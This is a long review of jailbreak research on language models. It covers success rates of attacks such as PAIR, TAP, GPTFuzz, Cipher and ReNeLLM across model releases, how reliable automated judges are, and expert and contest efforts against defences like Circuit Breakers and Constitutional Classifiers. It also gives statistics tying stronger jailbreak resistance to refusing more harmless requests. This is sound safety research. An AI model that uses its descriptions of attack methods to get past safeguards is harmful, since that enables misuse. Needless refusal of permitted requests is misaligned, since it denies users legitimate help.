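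The biggest setback was GPT-4o. Its first release answered as many plain questions as the June 2023 release of GPT-4, but PAIR succeeded on 89% of questions with GPT-4o and 50% with GPT-4. In Mehrotra and colleagues' PAIR tests, which used different requests, GPT-4o was also easier to jailbreak than GPT-4. The two teams worked independently, so the result is unlikely to be due to one set of questions or one judge.

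GPT-4o became harder to jailbreak with each update in 2024. Between May and November, the success rate of GPTFuzz, which starts from handwritten jailbreaks, fell by 33 points, while PAIR's fell by 12 and TAP's by 14. Liu and colleagues expected some improvement because jailbreaks had become a prominent topic that year and OpenAI was bound to work on them.

#### Did each release face a new search?

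In their overview, Liu and colleagues say they generate the attacks with stand-in models and then test them on different versions of the target. But in their account of the jailbreak tests, a helper model uses the target's own replies to revise each prompt, which is how PAIR and TAP normally work. The second description implies a separate search for each release, though they never say so outright.

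The results don't show whether Liu and colleagues reused prompts found on another model or ran a new search. TAP did worse than plain questions on the June 2023 release of GPT-4. That would be unsurprising if the prompts were reused, but it is also possible with a new search, because TAP sends only its own rewritten versions of the question. If they did reuse prompts, a new search would probably have succeeded more often, so their figures would understate how vulnerable the later releases were.

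#### Doubts about the plain-question scores

The plain-question scores are less reliable than the rest of the table. Liu and colleagues recorded no successes on Llama 2 7B, while Chu and colleagues found that the same model answered 31% of the same questions. The fall to zero on the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 also conflicts with the results of Shen and colleagues, who found no change in the rate for plain questions.

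Liu and colleagues' method also counts some replies that aren't refusals as rejections. The original Llama 7B had no training to refuse, yet it was scored as rejecting 97% of plain questions. Most of those replies must have failed for some other reason, such as rambling or continuing the question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues also treat high scores on "clean" queries as evidence that Alibaba's Qwen models resist public jailbreaks, so these queries may have contained more than the bare question. Neither doubt affects the comparison between releases under PAIR.

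#### What safety training changed in one small model

To find out why updates had uneven effects, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on about 20,000 safety examples. PAIR's success rate fell from 83% to 14% and TAP's from 84% to 9%, while GPTFuzz's fell only from 86% to 56%. Training alone can therefore greatly reduce the success of standard adaptive attacks, at least on a small model that started with weak safeguards. The results would be weaker evidence of this if the attack prompts came from a search on the original model, since those prompts might fail just because the model had changed.

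The training also damaged some of the model's other abilities. Its accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive or negative dropped from 84% to 52%, close to chance. Its scores also fell on two other language tasks, but rose on two where they had been near zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that a similar trade-off explains why the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best of the three releases but did worst on ordinary classification.

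### Conflicting results for Llama

*Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) tested four attacks on ten models from 2023 and 2024, using 500 prompts per attack. Two use fixed templates. Cipher disguises the request in a simple code, and Jailbroken tells the model to ignore its rules. The other two, GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM, revise their prompts as they go. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, such as completing a story. The table gives success rates in per cent.

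| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 77 | 57 | 1 | 56 | 83 | 71 |
| Jailbroken | 12 | 28 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| GPTFuzz | 16 | 89 | 35 | 41 | 39 | 44 |
| ReNeLLM | 52 | 77 | 61 | 75 | 95 | 52 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that newer versions are not consistently safer. They describe Llama 2 as safer than Llama 3.1 against all four attacks, although Cipher worked better on the smaller Llama 2 model. GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo against every attack except GPTFuzz. Three successive versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, differed little. ReNeLLM succeeded on 81%, 89% and 87% of prompts.

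AIM became less effective on the newer Llama models, but the other fixed templates did not. Cipher's success rate rose from 1% on the older 70B model to 56% on the newer one. Meta's training against role-play prompts evidently did not protect against every way of disguising a request.

Studies disagree on whether GPTFuzz succeeds more often on newer Llama models. Wei and colleagues found that its success rate rose from 16% on the small Llama 2 model to 89% on Llama 3.1, while Chu and colleagues found that it fell from 41% to 25%. Liu and colleagues' figures imply a small rise between Llama 2 and Llama 3, from 24% to 32%. The teams used different prompts and sampling settings. Chu and colleagues judged the model's single most likely reply, while Wei and colleagues sampled its words more randomly. Neither difference clearly explains the 64-point gap between these two teams' results on the same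 Llama 3.1 model, so it remains uncertain whether GPTFuzz's success rate rises or falls on newer models.

The results for PAIR and TAP are more consistent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PAIR's success rate fell from 57% to 41% between the small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and TAP's fell from 44% to 32%. Between the two 70B chat models, PAIR's rate fell from 58% to 50%, but TAP's rose from 43% to 53%. Chu and colleagues found almost no change between the small models. Depending on the study, Llama 3 was somewhat harder to jailbreak than Llama 2 or about the same, and both attacks succeeded against it at least 30% of the time in all of these tests.

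### Anthropic's and Google's models in 2023 and 2024

There are fewer direct comparisons for Claude and Gemini. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, PAIR and TAP worked almost as well on Gemini 1.0 Pro as on its predecessor, PaLM 2.

Claude's resistance rose and fell between releases. Claude 2.1 withstood both PAIR and the handwritten template from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Another team had some success with PAIR on the later Claude 3 Opus, and the template worked on about half of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

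### GPT-5 and Claude 4.5

More recent models have done much better against PAIR. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 121 models under the same conditions, with the providers' content filters left on. Its jailbreak score is the average of three tests, and a score of 100 means that no attack succeeded. Two tests use fixed attacks, one with manipulative instructions and role-play and the other with codes and ciphers. The third test uses PAIR.

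| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Handling plain harmful requests safely | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 70.5 | 99.3 | 67.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| Grok 3 | 47.4 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Grok 4 | 73.2 | 97.0 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 93.2 | 94.4 |

The average scores of the strongest models put an upper limit on PAIR's success rate against them. Claude 4.5 averaged 98.5 over three tests. No test score can exceed 100, so it must have scored at least 3 × 98.5 − 200 = 95.5 on each, which means PAIR succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. The same calculation gives a maximum of 29.4% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's average is too low to give a useful limit, but Liu and colleagues had measured a PAIR success rate of at least 77% on all three of its 2024 releases.

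These gains cannot come only from blocking old prompts, because PAIR writes new ones for each target. They fit with the low success rates Franco reported for TAP on Anthropic's models in 2026. But PAIR had been public since 2023, so developers had time to train their models and filters on the kinds of prompt it writes. A model's resistance to PAIR is therefore weaker evidence that it would resist a new method, or PAIR with a stronger attacker model.

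The scores for plain harmful requests did not predict these jailbreak results. GPT-4o handled plain harmful requests slightly better than GPT-5, and Claude 3.5 slightly better than Claude 4.5, but both older models were far easier to jailbreak. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B is a more extreme case, scoring 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks but only 85.6 for plain harmful requests. The two tests use different requests and judges, so the gap may not be exact, but it suggests that a model can be better at recognising an attack than at recognising a harmful request.

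Across all models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two scores. GPT-5 and Grok 4 follow this pattern compared with their predecessors. Claude 4.5 is an exception, because it is harder to jailbreak than Claude 3.5 but refuses fewer harmless requests.

Jailbreak resistance was also the most uneven of the nine properties that Deniz and colleagues measured. Within a single test, the average model scored 47 points higher on its best category than on its worst.

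## How far the published success rates can be trusted

Studies can report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model. Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60% for PAIR on the June 2023 release of GPT-4, while Chu and colleagues measured 80% and Liu and colleagues 50%. The last two teams used the same 160 questions, though Liu and colleagues may have reused prompts found by attacking another model. Since 2024, several teams have tested how much of such disagreement comes from judges, request sets and small samples.

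### How often judges are wrong

Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each attack succeeded. A reply counted as a success only if it added something to the question, gave the attacker what they wanted, and contained some of the requested content. Three people labelled 640 randomly chosen replies, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict on 94.84% of them, or all but about 33. That is good agreement, but the figure combines all models and attacks, so GPT-4's mistakes could still have favoured some of them.

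Timm and colleagues' automated judges agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 replies. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. They missed 33% of successes in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model that was equally vulnerable in both areas could look safer in biology.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If a judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, a true success rate α appears on average as

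tα + f(1 − α).

The same judge can understate high success rates and overstate low ones. With Timm and colleagues' error rates, a true rate of 50% would appear as 39%, while a true rate of 2% would appear as almost 4%, and more than half of the apparent successes in the second case would be false alarms.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make the comparison between them unfair. In Chouldechova and colleagues' worked example, two models each comply with half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on one model and misses more real successes on the other.

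*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine automated judges, seven older and two new, with five human labellers. The labellers scored 1,361 replies that 17 jailbreak methods drew from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. The table shows how far each judge overestimated harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well its ranking of the methods on GPT-3.5 matched the labellers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

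| Judge | Average overestimate | Match with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases of refusal | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| Asking a model whether the reply is a refusal | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| PICT, a prompt that asks a model about harmful content | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's original judge | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | −0.16 | −0.10 |
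| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Phrase matching tended to rank the less harmful methods higher, so it could mislead even researchers who only wanted to know which attack worked best. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT themselves, but HarmBench's classifier, which another team built, did almost as well.

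The StrongREJECT judge uses a stricter test of success than non-refusal. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply scores the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is. On GPT-4o, the best of 37 jailbreak methods averaged 0.74, and most scored below 0.2. Choosing the best method separately for each request raised the average to 0.95.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. The four it tested, including HarmBench's classifier, did only slightly better on average than random guessing. However, people labelled only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded nearly all the plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly. The result therefore applies to difficult replies, not to the full range of replies in a normal test.

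The labels also suggest that many reported successes were false. The paper counts 1,437 harmful replies out of 6,642 (22%), but its text gives the harmful share as 78%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says low harmfulness scores were more common than high ones. If so, people rejected almost four-fifths of the successes that the StrongREJECT judge reported.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges wrongly counting responses as successful jailbreaks is an especially serious problem for Best-of-N, although Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false alarms from their published rates through manual checks. For other studies, the paper suggests multiplying the reported rate by the share of reported successes that people confirm. If people confirmed half, a reported 80% would become 40%. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back successes that the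 judge missed.

Using several judges reveals some of these errors. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score replies from the same three models, from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and all three judges agreed on each of them. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft, which does not affect the success rate. In several other rounds, though, one judge used alone would have given a different verdict from the panel.

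*ADVERSA* also found that the attacker model sometimes refused to write an attack, a source of error that no judge can correct. Three rounds against Gemini were lost this way, and in preliminary tests GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. If a study counts rounds lost to refusals as failed attacks, the target looks safer than it is. Owiredu-Ashley warns against generalising from the experiment, which had only one conversation for each combination of model and request.

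### Compliant answers that are wrong or useless

An assistant can agree to a harmful request and still give no useful help. One study reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, and its example was the opening of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues later tried to reproduce the result, they read full replies and found nothing that anyone could act on.

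*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined replies that were invented, incoherent or beside the point. Experts reviewed 200 replies and found 90 harmful. AdvBench's phrase-matching judge counted 95 successes, but only 40 of those replies were harmful. Its total was nearly right because the 50 harmful replies it missed almost offset the 55 harmless ones it accepted. HarmBench's classifier counted 110 successes, of which 70 were harmful.

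Mei and colleagues built a stricter judge, BabyBLUE, which runs further checks on the responses that HarmBench's classifier counts as successes. Depending on the request, it tests whether the text is coherent, the facts match an expert's answer and any code runs. Among the responses in the expert review, BabyBLUE counted 79 successes, of which the experts judged 68 to be real. The next table gives success rates, in per cent, on requests that Mei and colleagues added or rewrote, mostly about weapons, drugs and hacking.

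| Attack and target | Phrase matching | HarmBench classifier | BabyBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna 7B | 74 | 50 | 28 |
| TAP on Vicuna 7B | 69 | 29 | 20 |
| PAIR on Llama 2 7B | 29 | 12 | 4 |
| TAP on Llama 2 7B | 31 | 9 | 0 |

BabyBLUE only removes successes counted by HarmBench's classifier, rejecting answers that are not correct and usable, so it can never give a higher rate. The drop can still be large. TAP's success rate on Llama 2 falls from 31% to 0%.

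It is hard to check whether an answer about weapons is correct, and publishing a good one would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or biology, attacked them with eight jailbreak methods, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost in the jailbroken answers:

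(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

The loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaking varied greatly between attacks. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, while many-shot jailbreaking reduced it very little. A high success rate did not predict a small loss of accuracy. Larger models did not lose less, and harder problems did not consistently increase the loss.

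Nikolić and colleagues tested a model's real safety training by rewording mathematics problems so that they appeared to involve bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of these. Under the PAIR and TAP attacks, it answered more than 99%, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded around unicorns and magic potions, so odd wording alone did not explain the drop.

An attack with a 100% success rate can still produce few correct answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 94% of the school mathematics problems. An attack that always gets an answer but loses 91% of that accuracy would produce about eight correct answers per 100 problems, while one that gets an answer only half the time but loses no accuracy would produce 47. Nikolić and colleagues did not test random search, the attack that reached 100% on ten models, so their study does not show how much accuracy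 it lost.

Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make answers worse, both on Dolphin and on ordinary test questions put to GPT-4o. But they considered PAIR one of the few effective methods, whereas Nikolić and colleagues found that it caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference, because rewording an open question can still leave the answer useful, while changing one number in a mathematics question makes the answer wrong. In some versions of PAIR, Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model to leave the question itself unchanged, but the story around the question could still distract the target model.

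### Duplicate, mild and unanswerable requests

The set of requests used to test an attack can distort its measured success rate. *Position* (2025), a critique of safety testing, describes many of these sets as small, repetitive and limited to English. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench. An attack that works on one of these will probably work on the others, so they provide much less evidence than 24 requests on different subjects. They raise the overall rate if the attack works on them and lower it if it doesn't.

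Some test questions have no proper answer. One in Shen and colleagues' set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Another set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should not have. No jailbreak can get a correct answer to either, though a lenient judge might accept an invented one.

Mild questions have a larger effect. The eight models that Chu and colleagues tested answered 86% of plain questions about political activities and 78% of those about unauthorised practice (legal advice, for example). These and four other mild categories accounted for more than three-quarters of all answers to plain questions. Without these six categories, the average baseline would fall from 41% to about 15%.

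The average rate under attack was 67% on political questions, the highest of any category but 19 points below the baseline. Many of these questions began with "can you", so a model could truthfully answer yes without producing any campaign material. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the categories were not matched for difficulty, so a higher rate on politics than on crime does not show that safety training is weaker on politics.

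### What 50 out of 50 means

Most of the tests in these studies used between 50 and a few hundred requests. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. When all n attempts succeed, its lower limit is

n / (n + 1.96²).

For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 50 / 53.84, or about 93%. A one-sided limit, which bounds the rate only from below, is 94%. The table gives Wilson intervals for other results.

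| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random search on Llama 3 8B | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |
| TAP on GPT-4 Turbo | 42 of 50 | 71–92% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, same study | 22 of 50 | 31–58% |
| Every question in one of Chu and colleagues' categories | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Suffixes on Claude 2 | 8 of 388 | 1–4% |
| Conversations in *ADVERSA* | 4 of 15 | 11–52% |

The difference between TAP and PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo is too large to be chance. The perfect score in a ten-question category is evidence that the attack usually works there, but little more. The confidence intervals are accurate only if the requests are independent and representative, so duplicate requests make the real uncertainty larger.

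More requests would narrow the intervals. Souly and colleagues calculated that with their 313 requests they could estimate an average score to within 0.05 with 90% confidence. But a larger sample does not correct a biased judge or a badly chosen question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it cannot.

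### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each estimate must be accurate (measurement validity). Comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply lacks conceptual coherence, however accurate the judge is. They liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

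One experiment shows how the number of tries can change a conclusion. It tested Llama 2 models on 100 harmful questions under 49 sampling settings. The chance that a single reply complied stayed at about 20% under nearly all of the settings. The chance that at least one of 49 replies complied rose considerably as the sampling became more random, because more questions went from almost no chance of an answer to a small one. The settings mostly did not make the models more vulnerable to a single attempt, although an earlier study had concluded that some settings made them more vulnerable.

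Success rates may also not be comparable if the tested systems had different filters. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, while Deniz and colleagues left providers' filters on. Testers cannot remove a filter that the provider controls, such as the one Zou and colleagues suspected in Claude's chat interface.

Repeating the same test doesn't guarantee validity either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a developer may have trained a newer model on the test's questions. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so a newer model's lower jailbreak success rate on it could partly reflect training on its requests.

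### Which findings hold up

Rankings within one study are usually more reliable than the rates themselves. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula implies that the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f, where t is the share of real successes the judge accepts and f is the share of failures it accepts. Such errors make the gap smaller but cannot reverse it, as long as t is larger than f. In Mei and colleagues' tests, Vicuna 7B was easier to jailbreak than Llama 2 7B under all three judges for six of the seven attacks, although changing the judge cut the rates by more than half.

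The exceptions arise when a judge is less accurate on one model's replies than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear case in Andriushchenko and colleagues' results. For one version of the attack, a phrase-matching judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude 3 Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judging the same attack gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order, so rankings based on phrase matching alone deserve little confidence.

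Large differences measured under the same rules remain after these corrections. For example, the success rate of public prompts fell sharply with the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5, and PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 doubled when Chu and colleagues ran a new search instead of reusing prompts found on Vicuna. PAIR's decline from 48% on Llama 2 to 41% on Llama 3.1 is much less certain, because with 160 questions per model, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points.

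Reported success rates near 100% can be trusted as a measure of how often an attack gets an assistant to answer, at least where several judges agree. Few of the studies checked whether the answers were correct, so the rates can't be trusted as a measure of how often the attack produces useful help.

Comparisons of exact rates across papers are the least reliable. PAIR's success rates on GPT-4 differed by 30 points between studies of the same release, so a smaller gap between papers may not reflect any difference between the models. A larger gap, such as the drop in TAP's success rate from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.8, probably reflects a real improvement.

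## Expert attempts to break deployed and defended assistants

Standard attacks such as PAIR and TAP now do badly against some assistants, but this shows little about what a skilled attacker could do with time to study a particular defence. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by hiring experts, holding contests and building automated searches aimed at specific defences. These attacks have usually succeeded eventually, so several studies report how many hours or dollars an attack took as well as how often it worked.

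### Human testers against four defended models

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Most had already probed at least three leading models before their release. All four defences changed the model itself rather than adding a separate filter. RR and Cygnet alter the model's internal activity to steer it away from harmful content. LAT trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs its internal states, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

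The testers used an ordinary chat window. They could send as many messages as they liked but could not see token probabilities or write the start of the model's reply. Each tester had 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked every success the reviewers had approved.

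On 240 HarmBench requests, the human testers succeeded against Cygnet 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though under different conditions. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on the other three defences and counted an attempt as successful if any of the six worked. The human testers' success rates were still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher.

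About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one message, but this does not prove that conversation was their main advantage. The testers could also change their whole approach after a refusal, while the automated attacks ran with default settings that nobody had adapted to these defences. Li and colleagues suggest that future work limit human testers to a single message, which would help to separate the two explanations.

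The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than RR, but the testers broke Cygnet more often.

Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes on DERTA, 13.9 on RR, 16.5 on Cygnet and 17.3 on LAT. These averages leave out failed attempts and cannot exceed 30 minutes, so they make the defences look easier to break than they were. A defence that stopped all but the quickest attacks could have the shortest average. Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between the average time and the success rate.

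The testers also attacked RMU, a method meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. They had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate at recovering the knowledge was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their success rate against any of the other defences. They had no technical training in biosecurity, which may have held them back.

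### Twelve defences under redesigned attacks

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations adapted automated attacks to 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The automated attacks share a basic loop in which a program proposes inputs, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising inputs to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the best candidates. In another, reinforcement learning also adjusts the attacker model's weights to make it better at attacking the specific defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand.

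| Defence | Designed to stop | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Emphasise the user's real task | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
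| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Filter text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Bypassed in every case |

Only the first two rows concern jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers introduced RR, so human testers and an automated search have both broken defences of this kind. The other ten results concern prompt injection and are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, although the defences rely on similar training and filters.

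Where both figures are available, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded.

PromptGuard is a version of the Meta filter that cut random search's success to zero in Chu and colleagues' jailbreak tests. Nasr and colleagues' search got past it more than 90% of the time, but it used the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant would not normally see. These rates are for a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power. Most of the defences were research projects, though Model Armor is a Google product.

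Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 participants attacked some of the prompt-injection defences. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on every task. The participants' result is collective, so it does not show that a typical participant did better than the search.

### Anthropic's safeguard classifiers

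Anthropic has tested a defence built for a commercial assistant, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The defence is a pair of classifiers aimed mainly at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's input, and the other reads the reply as the assistant produces it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

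Anthropic then invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain. 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a version of Claude protected by early classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions. None found an attack that drew answers to most of the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so this result does not apply directly to a usable product.

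A revised version was much less obstructive. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge's eight levels. Four people completed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

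In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor that screens every conversation using little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

These totals combine many people's time, so they are hard to compare with one expert's time. In the 2024 test, the 3,000 hours averaged about 16 per participant, and many participants probably tried similar ideas. A few hours from a specialist may be a harder test than hundreds of hours from people new to the system.

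### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has directly measured the time specialists spend on attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

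Some systems had nonetheless become much harder to break. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, but needed a new attack and more than seven hours to break the later one.

This comparison covers only two systems, which the Institute does not name, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. It shows how much defences can improve but does not measure the average improvement. The Institute also found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that some assistants answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

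Protection was stronger against biological misuse than against other harmful content. Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that an attack took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies described attack time as "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the expert's skill and prior knowledge, and it measures how long an attack takes to discover, not to reuse. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes, as happened with the earlier of the two systems.

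More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences.

Researchers disagree about how much an extra seven hours is worth. Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day on a cluster of ordinary processors, and they deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The UK AI Security Institute argues that delay has value even when a defence eventually fails, because strong safeguards on the most capable systems can hold back misuse while governments and other defenders prepare for those capabilities to become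 cheap and widespread.

Both positions are reasonable. A seven-hour attack shows that the safeguard cannot guarantee a refusal, but the safeguard may still deter someone with little skill or patience. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. Delay helps less, though, if the same person can switch to an equally capable assistant with weaker defences.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

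In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested how much assistants differed. They built attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of techniques. One experienced tester designed the other 500, choosing techniques that tended to work but not tailoring them to any particular model.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those in a domain, it was tried on another 24, and if it worked on at least half of those 24, it was tried on all 72 in that domain. Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

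This screening saved money without losing many good candidates. An attack with a 75% chance of success on each request would fail the first stage less than 3% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-designed combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
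| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same domains, which suggests that the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random attacks could also exploit.

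The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, which also puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 at $24. All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend, since someone without the software would have to build it or search for jailbreaks by hand.

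Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running a new search for every model and request would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore do not rule out a universal jailbreak for either model.

Even for fixed attacks, zero successes in 1,000 random trials does not rule out universal jailbreaks. By the same Wilson interval used for the earlier success rates, the true share of successful combinations could be as high as about 0.4%. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them could in principle be universal jailbreaks.

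A model with no known universal jailbreak can still fail on individual requests. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.8, but TAP had some success against both in Franco's tests.

#### A strict threshold, especially in biology

The automated judges missed almost a quarter of real successes. If their error rates applied to every attack, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75%. The leaderboard would then omit many attacks that worked on, for example, 90% of requests.

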